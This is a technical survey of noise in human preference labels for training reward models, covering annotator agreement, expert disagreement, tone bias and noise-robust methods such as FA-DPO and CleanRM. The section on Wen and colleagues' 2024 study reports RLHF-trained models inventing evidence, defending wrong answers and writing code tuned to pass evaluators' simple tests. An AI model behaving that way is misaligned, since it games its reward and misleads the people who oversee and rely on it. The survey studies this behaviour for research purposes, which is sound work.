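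Disagreements between people and a model do not show which of them is wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared human preferences between answers with a language model's scores for correctness. People called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and their choices matched the model's scores in 41 of the other 57. The 16 mismatches would give a human error rate of 28% only if the model's scores were always right.

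### Errors hidden by a confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by telling language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Requested tone | Errors found by researchers | Errors found by crowdworkers | Minimum share missed |
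|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 43% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 91% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the researchers were right, that their smaller set was typical, and that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. If some of those reports were wrong, the crowdworkers missed even more errors.

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so their figures are uncertain, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The difference between researchers and crowdworkers on assertive responses is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased.

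A confident tone makes annotators less likely to notice the mistake when they compare a wrong answer with a cautious correct one, but it does no such harm when the confident answer is correct. When one answer is confident and the other cautious, the flip rate should therefore depend on which is correct, contrary to the assumption of symmetric flips. Two comparisons with the same gap in quality should also have different flip rates if the worse response is confident in one and cautious in the other. This conflicts with condition (a) of boundary-consistent noise, which lets flip rates depend only on the score that orders the comparisons.

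Crowdworkers checked responses for errors one at a time instead of choosing between two, so the table does not give flip rates for comparisons. Two other findings suggest that choices would show a similar bias. Factual errors reduced overall quality scores much less than refusals did, even when annotators noticed the errors. More assertive responses also scored higher (correlation 0.68), although better responses may sound more assertive.

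Complex language did not have the same effect. Researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of responses written in technical language and 25% of those written in simple language, while crowdworkers found them in 4.4% and 5.1%. Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both styles and did not clearly miss more in the technical one.

Annotators' instructions can change how they judge. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, the overall scores of annotators who were asked to look for specific errors were more closely related to those errors than the scores of annotators who gave only a score. A flip rate measured with a checklist may therefore be wrong when the same annotators work without one.

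### Wrong answers that most evaluators accept

Even a large one-sided bias is compatible with bounded noise if both flip rates stay below one half. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators could fail to meet this condition. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model to produce outputs that score well under a reward meant to reflect human judgement.

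In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. In the second task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

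| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After a model was trained with RLHF, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers to questions about passages. A right answer and a wrong one are not a near tie in any ordinary sense. Calling them close because evaluators found them hard to tell apart would make "close" mean only "likely to cause errors".

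The evaluators' mistakes followed patterns that a better model could exploit. When answering questions, the trained model invented or selected evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. When writing programs, it learned to pass the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

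The error rates are higher than they might be for ordinary questions because Wen and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer as the alternative and calculated acceptance rates only for tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They found that the training code cut passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

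Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model, using a newer model and full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. This problem also disappeared when they used the newer model with shortened passages, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study.

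Their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such misleading answers as often. It weakens the finding about people less, because the evaluators had the passages and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The bounded noise assumption fails if such answers exist and a model can produce them, regardless of why it learned to.

It is still unclear whether people would make the same mistakes when comparing two full responses, because the evaluators saw an argument for only one answer. A second response that argued for the right answer might have exposed invented evidence, and the flip rate could then have been below one half. A short, cautious second response might not have helped much.

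If the error rate carried over, the bounded-noise test could certify the worse response. Suppose B is certainly better, but annotators choose the persuasive response A 70.2% of the time, as in the second row of the table. A developer who assumes that flip rates never exceed 0.4 would use a cut-off of 0.7, so the test would certify A as better.

A developer could easily identify responses that come from a particular trained model or have a confident tone, but could not easily exclude the problem cases in advance, because the high error rate applies only to the responses that are wrong. The condition ρ_A + ρ_B < 1 could still hold, because evaluators might seldom reject a persuasive answer that is right. But that condition alone does not ensure that the majority of recorded labels is correct.

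### Why noise estimates for whole datasets differ so much

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports five noise estimates, ranging from 1.44% to 47.77%, including the one for HH-RLHF quoted earlier. Each estimate is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions.

| Dataset | What people or models judged | Flagged labels |
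|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of one response | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality of one response | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Better of two responses | 38.97% |
| SHP | Better of two responses | 47.77% |

The low and high estimates come from different kinds of labels. The paper trains on single responses, and its count of 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF is twice the 160,800 comparisons in that dataset's main training set. It therefore appears to treat each comparison as two labels, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected one.

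Labeling each response as "chosen" or "rejected" without considering its opponent makes correct choices look like errors. Suppose annotators always choose the better of two randomly selected responses to a prompt. A response that is better than 70% of the alternatives still loses 30% of the time, when it is paired with an even better one. A classifier given the exact rank of every response but not its opponent would predict "chosen" for the top half and "rejected" for the bottom half. Its predictions would differ from 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

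Cleanlab does not flag every disagreement, so it would flag fewer labels in this ideal case. But real classifiers cannot rank responses perfectly. If a classifier could barely distinguish chosen from rejected responses, Cleanlab could flag close to half of the labels, however careful the annotators had been. The 47.77% figure for SHP may therefore reflect how hard it is to tell from one response alone whether it won.

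The low figures are not reliable error rates either. If HelpSteer's annotators consistently overrated long responses, a classifier would learn to predict those ratings, and Cleanlab would not flag them as errors. It would be more likely to flag an accurate rating that went against the bias.

Cleanlab's method also assumes class-dependent noise, an assumption the paper rejects for preference data. The paper's training method adds the assumption that responses with similar representations have similar true scores. Like clusterability, this assumption can fail when changing one digit makes a response wrong. The training method discards a share of the data equal to Cleanlab's estimate, so errors in that estimate directly affect training.

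Estimating a separate noise level for each prompt does not avoid these problems. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a number to each prompt, meant to adjust for how much its comparisons vary. In an example constructed for the paper, two prompts have comparisons with the same stated strength and the same model preference per token, but response lengths vary more for one prompt, and that prompt gets a higher fitted number. Dividing by length removes this difference, but according to the paper, even the corrected number does not necessarily measure annotators' noise.

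## Observed agreement among annotators, experts and similar comparisons

Noise estimates for whole datasets are hard to interpret, so a developer who wants flip rates may prefer to collect extra labels or pool similar comparisons. These methods assume that the true preference is the same for everyone judging a comparison, that trusted labels are right, or that similar comparisons share labels or flip rates. Public datasets contain much evidence about annotators and experts, but very little about similar comparisons.

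### Datasets with several labels per comparison

The three-label equations apply only when at least three people judge the same comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose the best of four responses. *Artificial Hivemind* introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. The table compares these two datasets with those from earlier sections.

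| Dataset | Comparisons | People judging each one |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 2 crowdworkers and 2 experts |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Infinity-Chat | 500 | 25 |

If 70% of a population prefers A, raising the number of labels from three to 25 cuts the standard error of the estimated share from 0.26 to 0.09.

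A dataset is useful here only if its creators publish each person's choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the participant who gave it, but only one participant rated each comparison. *Whose Gold?* describes HelpSteer2 as it was first released, with only average scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual annotations. Zhang and colleagues had released those annotations, along with MultiPref's, for their study *Diverging Preferences*.

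Agreement is low in the unfiltered labels. Zhang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890, but only after removing outlying votes and the most disputed comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the same kind of filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They kept the three most similar votes on each comparison and discarded the 10% of comparisons where even those votes were far apart.

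### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted comparisons where annotators chose different winners and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, at least one annotator on each side considered their chosen response significantly better, so those annotators did not see a near tie.

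The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes to them. One disagreement could have several. The most common causes were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
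| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row counts mistakes made by the language models, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others. The taxonomy has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. A reader looking for a reason to disagree can usually find one in two long responses, even if the real reason was haste. When three of the researchers classified the same disagreements, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The study therefore shows that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but it does not measure how many came from misclicks or careless reading.

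*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation in labels from systematic variation, which a model could learn. One way to tell them apart is to have the same people label the same comparisons again. Suppose annotators agree with their own earlier choices 82% of the time and with other people's 65% of the time. If random errors are independent and equally likely on every label, 82% self-agreement implies an error rate of 10%. With that error rate, 65% agreement between people implies that their true preferences split about 84–16.

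None of the datasets in the table provides both figures. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the first, 68% overall, but not the second, because each participant judged answers to their own queries.

Some carelessness is easy to catch, and the same study removed 151 of its 972 original judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Less obvious carelessness is hard to distinguish from unusual but consistent taste, because both make an annotator disagree with the majority about equally often. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators during training. It found a reliable majority and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight, and this pattern held for different language models and starting assumptions. However, a low reliability score could reflect either carelessness or unusual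 taste.

Underspecified prompts call for a different remedy. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what such a server is designed to do, and the other displays a command prompt. Annotators who disagree about which is better may have interpreted the request differently, and each may be right under their own interpretation. A developer could test this by stating what the user meant and collecting new labels. If annotators then agree, the original disagreement came from the ambiguous prompt rather than from carelessness or a difference in values.

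Clarifying the prompt does not remove differences in values. In the Community Alignment project, 15,000 people from five countries chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, a reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort or secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone would not predict an annotator's choice.

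Ordinary preference datasets probably understate these differences because their responses are too alike. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average across 21 models. Annotators cannot disagree about religious and secular advice if both responses are secular. Length and format may therefore be prominent in the MultiPref disagreements partly because the models wrote responses that differed little in values.

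### When groups of annotators have different true preferences

Stable differences between groups can make the three-label equations return the wrong group's preference. Suppose experts judge by accuracy and crowdworkers by presentation. The two criteria favour the same response in 80% of comparisons, responses A and B win equally often, and everyone misapplies their own criterion 10% of the time.

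A developer collects labels from two crowdworkers and one expert, and estimates a separate flip rate for each. The crowdworkers agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with the expert only 69% of the time. The estimated flip rates are then 0.10 for each crowdworker and 0.26 for the expert. If the true preference is for the more accurate response, these estimates wrongly make the expert look less reliable than the crowdworkers.

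The equations fit the data perfectly because the three labels are independent given presentation, which is a hidden variable. They are not independent given accuracy, since the two crowdworkers agree about presentation even when it favors the less accurate response. With two experts and one crowdworker, the same calculation would recover accuracy, so what the method treats as true depends on which group supplies more labels.

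A developer could detect the problem with two labels from each group. If flip rates are constant, a single true label cannot produce 82% agreement within both groups and only 69% between them. Anyone could run this check on MultiPref, which has two labels from each group and includes annotator identifiers. With three labels from each group, a developer could solve the equations separately for experts and crowdworkers, but would still have to decide which group's preference to use.

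It is less clear that experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref really have different preferences. *Whose Gold?* examined the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

Chance could explain a reversal rate of that size. If all four annotators had the same true preference and a flip rate of 0.2, and nobody recorded ties, two pairs that each agreed internally would pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. A better test would divide each comparison's four annotators into random pairs and count the reversals. If experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, random pairs should reverse each other as often as the expert and crowdworker pairs do.

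The choice between experts and crowdworkers can still matter when their differences are random, because a reward model trains on individual labels. *Whose Gold?* found the same ranking of six language models with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a model's average win rate, but they remain in the individual labels.

### How well experts agree with each other

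A trusted subset requires correct labels, but the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Ties account for some of this disagreement; according to *ResponseRank* (2025), they made up about 26% of individual judgements in a filtered version of the dataset. Random verdicts in the same overall proportions would agree a little over a third of the time, so the experts did only modestly better than chance.

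If every comparison has one right verdict, the experts' average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate, or 25%. This is too high for a trusted subset, although some of the errors would come from calling a close comparison a tie. If there is no single right verdict, an expert's label records that expert's preference and cannot be used to check anyone else's.

ResponseRank describes the experts in MultiPref as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, which is a fairly modest standard. Such a degree helps with a factual question about chemistry, but it does not determine how long the explanation should be.

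Different groups of experts also disagree. The creators of MT-Bench, an earlier set of human judgements of chatbot answers, labelled some comparisons and recruited experts to label them too. On the 246 comparisons where each group was internally unanimous, *Whose Gold?* found that the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

Practising lawyers did not reliably identify the better response either. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers prompted one language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. If the intended order were always right, about a third of the labels would be wrong in a trusted subset with one lawyer's label per comparison. Some documents may not have turned out as intended, so the lawyers' actual error rate could be lower. Combining all the lawyers' choices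 within a task helped a great deal, producing rankings whose correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908.

*Whose Gold?* also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often whatever the difference in quality between the models. Their verdicts differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51.4% between widely separated ones, under a rule that assigns a verdict even when a group is split. This appears to conflict with boundary-consistent noise, but quality was measured as an average for each model. A strong model can give a poor answer to one prompt, so many comparisons between unequal models may still be close.

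### Choosing only clear cases

Researchers often make labels more reliable by dropping comparisons people find difficult. After the filtering described above, Wang and colleagues excluded another 22% of comparisons because the average preference rounded to zero, which raised kappa from 0.843 to 0.878. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons in which people had called one response "much better". The main analysis in *Whose Gold?* kept only 27.6% of MultiPref.

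A trusted subset chosen this way understates flip rates, and the effect can be large. In the earlier example, half of the comparisons have a flip rate of 0.05 and the other half 0.40. Suppose a developer collects three labels for each comparison and treats it as gold if all three agree. About 86% of the easy comparisons pass, compared with 28% of the hard ones, so three-quarters of the gold set comes from the easy half.

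The developer then checks a fourth annotator against the gold labels and finds a flip rate of about 0.15, while the true average is 0.225. About 6% of the gold labels are wrong because three people happened to make the same mistake, almost always on a hard comparison.

Correcting the average would not be enough if the gold set contained no near ties, because a developer would then have no estimate of the flip rate where errors would be most common under boundary-consistent noise. The flip rate could rise sharply near ties or stay constant, and both patterns would fit the clear cases equally well.

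Close comparisons can still provide information. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had annotators score each response separately and then choose between them, with no option to call a tie. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined votes still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because filtering the votes inflates this one.

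A trusted subset for measuring errors should therefore start with a random sample and keep the comparisons that experts find hard. Several experts could label each comparison independently and mark the cases where they see no right answer. The developer would then know what share of the dataset the flip rates apply to.

### Experts and longer answers

Even a well-sampled trusted subset would miss a bias that experts share with everyone else. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4 as judges. All three tended to favour longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. The experts checked facts more carefully than the crowdworkers but still missed some errors.

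Clinicians' choices also depend on more than safety and accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. One model predicted the clinicians' choices from those scores, and another predicted them from surface features, which included length and, where available, the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. The surface features explained slightly more of the choices. This does not establish a bias, because a clear and complete answer can be better for a patient.

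The researchers also reversed a recorded choice whenever the clinician had scored the rejected response higher on accuracy or harmlessness. This treats these safety scores as the true preference, so a clinician who knowingly chose a much clearer answer over a marginally more accurate one would count as having made an error.

Reward models trained on specialists' choices give some indirect evidence about length and formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained separate reward models on choices from different groups of annotators, then tested them on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. Pairs counted as easy if the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, and as hard if the incorrect one was.

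| Training labels | Requirement for annotators | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None beyond ordinary screening | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | Work in software engineering | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The model trained on the scientists' choices lost almost as much accuracy on hard pairs as the one trained on general annotators' choices, and the one trained on the programmers' choices lost the most. The programmers had instructions to consider comments and coding style, so they may have preferred longer code for good reasons. The groups also judged different prompts, and the multilingual annotators worked for a different company. These results cannot isolate the effect of expertise, but they give no sign that specialist knowledge removes the influence of length.

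If experts also give longer responses a bonus, but a smaller one than crowdworkers do, trusting the experts' labels removes only the difference between the two bonuses and leaves the part both groups share.

In *Whose Gold?*, three language models agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the majority of experts, so such models are not a neutral alternative to human annotators.

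### Attributes as possible parts

Part-dependent noise requires parts with their own flip rates, and separately rated attributes are obvious candidates. *HelpSteer2* asked annotators to score every response for helpfulness and four other attributes. The table shows how closely each attribute followed helpfulness in the finished dataset and how well annotators agreed on it before the researchers improved the process.

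| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Initial agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Correctness scores are almost the same as overall helpfulness scores here, so it would be hard to estimate how much correctness separately contributes to errors. Annotators may have judged most responses mainly by their correctness, or they may have formed an overall impression and let it influence every score, which *JudgmentBench* describes as a known weakness of scoring by criteria. Coherence scores are also of little use for explaining errors, because nearly all the responses were coherent.

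Zhang and colleagues cited length in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements they examined, even though verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness. If some people prefer more detail and others less, these preferences could cancel out in the average while still changing many individual choices. A single length term could not describe both groups, so each would need its own flip rates.

The percentages in Zhang and colleagues' full taxonomy of causes add up to about 160% for each dataset, so a typical disagreement has more than one cause. Part-dependent noise does not allow these causes to interact. A developer could check whether they do by using trusted labels to measure errors on comparisons that differ only in length, only in accuracy, and in both.

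Attributes may also leave out part of what people judge. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers put documents in the intended order 54.2% of the time when they scored them against detailed criteria, and 66.9% of the time when they chose between two documents directly. A method that uses only the criteria would miss whatever else the lawyers noticed when they compared whole documents.

### Whether similar comparisons share labels or errors

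*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) quantifies clusterability with δ_k, an upper bound on the probability that an example and its k nearest neighbours have different true labels. Zhu, Song and Liu's method uses two neighbours and assumes that δ₂ is zero. Two literature searches found no estimate of δ₂ for preference comparisons and no measurement of whether neighbouring comparisons have similar flip rates, although such work may exist.

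*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) measured a different kind of similarity, between the two responses in each comparison. Paired responses were much more alike in HH-RLHF than in the other datasets. This could be a problem for methods that represent a comparison by the difference between its responses, since many HH-RLHF comparisons would then lie close to zero, and so close to the same comparisons with the responses swapped.

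There is also weak evidence that a comparison's text helps predict how much people will disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Given a strongly divided comparison and another one, their best models ranked the strongly divided one as more likely to divide people 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement therefore has some structure that carries over to new comparisons, as methods that share flip rates require. But the disagreements include differences in taste, so these results don't measure shared errors.

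Small gaps between the scores ordinary reward models gave the two responses did not predict strong disagreement. Ranking comparisons from smallest gap to largest gave results between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. If strong disagreement occurred mainly near ties, this ranking should have done better than guessing, unless the reward models estimated the gaps badly.

People's errors in labelling photographs seem to cluster. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that difficult human errors often form tight groups of similar images. This is encouraging for methods that assume smooth flip rates. But if most labels in a group are wrong, borrowing labels from neighbours would reinforce the errors.

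To measure the same things for comparisons of responses, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect at least 25 labels for each comparison, along with several independent expert labels, and decide whose preference counts as true.
2. Use a language model to represent the prompt and both responses together, in a way that changes when the responses swap places.
3. Find each comparison's two nearest neighbours, first allowing neighbours with the same prompt and then excluding them. Leave out neighbours that the same annotators judged.
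4. Count how often all three comparisons have the same true label. With the order of responses shuffled, unrelated comparisons would match 25% of the time.
5. Measure ρ_A and ρ_B against the expert labels, and check whether they are more similar between neighbours than between comparisons chosen at random.

If neighbours share a true label about 80% of the time, roughly 1,500 comparisons would be enough to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points. Each comparison needs many labels because a small sample of people often gets the majority preference wrong. When 60% of a population prefers A, most of a random sample of three people will prefer B 35% of the time, compared with 15% for a sample of 25.

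Infinity-Chat has enough labels, but its 500 comparisons come from only 50 prompts, so most neighbours would share a prompt. Its open-ended requests also have no single right answer. Community Alignment covers more prompts, but people chose only the best of four responses, so their choices do not show how they would rank the other three.

The researcher should also include pairs of comparisons that differ by one digit, such as the earlier pair with 408 and 468, to see whether their flip rates match even though their true labels differ.

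## Reward-model training experiments with artificially flipped preferences

Researchers lack good measurements of how human errors are distributed across similar comparisons. To test a correction for label noise on language models, they therefore usually treat an existing dataset as correct, flip some of its labels, train on the result and test on labels they didn't flip. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 show large gains in such tests, but the size of the gains depends heavily on which labels the researchers flip.

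### A flip rate learned alongside the language model

Xu and colleagues built their method, FA-DPO, on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary RLHF trains the language model to score well under a reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. At the best solution to that problem, the reward of a response y is

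β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference copy give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels the last term. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices probable. If β is 0.5 and training makes response A 7.4 times as likely as before while B's probability stays the same, the gap between their rewards is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

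FA-DPO adds a flip rate ε for each comparison. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

This reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. When p is 0.05, ordinary DPO trains the model towards the recorded choice with a weight of 0.95. With ε at 0.2, the weight falls to 0.12. It reaches zero when ε is 0.5, and above that the method trains the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

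A logistic model predicts ε from six features: the average and the absolute difference, across the two responses, of length, log-probability under the language model, and implied reward. Xu and colleagues assume that these features predict corrupted labels, whereas Bukharin and colleagues assume that corrupted labels are rare. Swapping the responses leaves all six features unchanged, so the model cannot represent a bias towards the longer response.

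Training starts with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It then alternates between updating the flip model for some batches with the language model held fixed and updating the language model with the flip model held fixed. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 98.6% with the warm-up and 85.0% without it.

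### Two theorems that need each other

Xu and colleagues prove that minimising the flip-aware loss on noisy data gives the same language model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data, if the flip rates are correct and none equals one half. They also prove that the flip model's parameters converge quickly to their true values if the language model already predicts the true preference probabilities.

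Each theorem assumes what the other is meant to establish. Neither shows that alternating updates reach the truth when both models start out wrong, and the updates could reach at least two wrong solutions. The flip model could set every ε close to zero while a flexible language model learns η̃ instead of η. This is the same no-errors solution that smooth flip rates allow. Alternatively, replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, so training could treat most labels as wrong and learn the opposite of every preference. The warm-up presumably steers training away from this second solution by starting the language model in agreement with the recorded labels, which works only if most of those labels are right.

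### A planted rule with no chance in it

The researchers used a second logistic model on the same kinds of features to choose which preferences to flip, and tuned it until the desired share of comparisons had a flip probability above 0.8. They flipped every comparison above that threshold and none below it, so each comparison's actual flip rate was either 1 or 0, as in the image experiments of Chen and colleagues.

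The table gives accuracy on clean test comparisons. The other methods include two that assume a single flip rate for the whole dataset.

| Language model and dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
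| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The flips barely reduce FA-DPO's performance, even though every label in the affected part of the data is wrong. The language model learns from the unaffected comparisons, so its predictions contradict the labels in the affected part, and the flip model uses these contradictions to learn where that part is. Xu and colleagues also made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, so that its flip model would not exactly match the planted one.

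But the design of the rule suits FA-DPO and makes its rivals fail. A method that assumes a single flip rate below one half cannot represent a region where all the labels are wrong. Real annotators also seem unlikely to be always right on one side of a line and always wrong on the other. Because the planted features do not depend on the order of the responses, the rule never flips a label because the recorded winner is shorter.

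HH_Golden is also an unusually easy dataset. Its chosen and rejected responses come from different distributions, and ordinary DPO gets 98.9% on it when no labels are flipped. A language model that learns to tell the two kinds of response apart can spot a flipped label without judging which response is better.

The paper also reports how often a language-model judge prefers each trained model's responses to those of the model before preference training. These win rates are a poor guide to whether a method has recovered the labels. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO with Pythia-1B picked the right response barely more often than chance but had a win rate of 64%. With 20% flipped, its accuracy was higher but its win rate was 56%.

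### One assumed rate for every comparison

Estimating a flip rate for each comparison may not be necessary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use one assumed rate for the whole dataset and treat it as a setting to tune. Their loss for a reward gap Δ between the recorded winner and loser is

−log((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)),

where a is the assumed flip rate divided by one minus that rate. With ε held fixed, this differs from the FA-DPO loss only by a constant, so the two methods would train a model in the same way if they used the same rate. Wang and colleagues apply it both to reward models and to DPO.

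They prove that the assumed flip rate can safely be too high. As long as it is below one half and no lower than the true rate, the loss is smallest when the model is certain of the truly preferred response. A single upper bound can therefore cover flip rates that vary from one comparison to the next. This is again the bounded-noise assumption, but here it requires no cut-offs and excludes no comparisons.

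The proof gets this by assuming that the true preference is always certain, so η is 0 or 1. Under that assumption even the length-biased annotators do no harm, because both of their flip rates are below one half. If true preferences can be weak, an assumed rate that is too high exaggerates them. Suppose 55% of people truly prefer A, nobody makes a mistake, and the developer assumes a rate of 0.4. The loss then leads the model to a probability of

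(0.55 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.75.

When η̃ is 0.6 or more, training pushes the model to certainty. The model still favors the more likely label, but it no longer reflects how strong the preference is.

Wang and colleagues trained on two sets of human comparisons, one of dialogues and one of summaries, with the labels as recorded and with 20% or 40% of them flipped. GPT-5 was the judge, comparing the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. For Llama-3.2-3B with 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the win rate was 69.8% for ordinary DPO and 85.6% for the corrected version. On summaries at the same flip rate, the win rate was 56.1% for ordinary DPO, 77.2% for the corrected version and 82.9% for Dr.DPO, which does not model flips.

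Of these experiments, the runs with no added flips come closest to testing the method on human error. The corrected version raised the win rate from 85.4% to 90.8% on dialogues and from 72.2% to 86.3% on summaries. Nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so these gains don't show that the method repaired annotators' mistakes. The loss also keeps the model from fitting surprising labels too closely, which could prevent overfitting even in a dataset without errors. If GPT-5 shares the annotators' preference for longer responses, its verdicts would not reveal that the model had learned that preference.

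### Matching noisy labels to a trusted subset

CleanRM, published by Pan and colleagues in October 2026, rates single responses as good or bad. Unlike FA-DPO and the single-rate loss, it estimates two separate flip rates for each example: μ(x), the probability that a good response is recorded as bad, and ν(x), the probability that a bad response is recorded as good. In principle, it could therefore represent errors that are more common in one direction.

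The method has two stages. In the first, a network predicts both rates for each noisy response and uses them to correct the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

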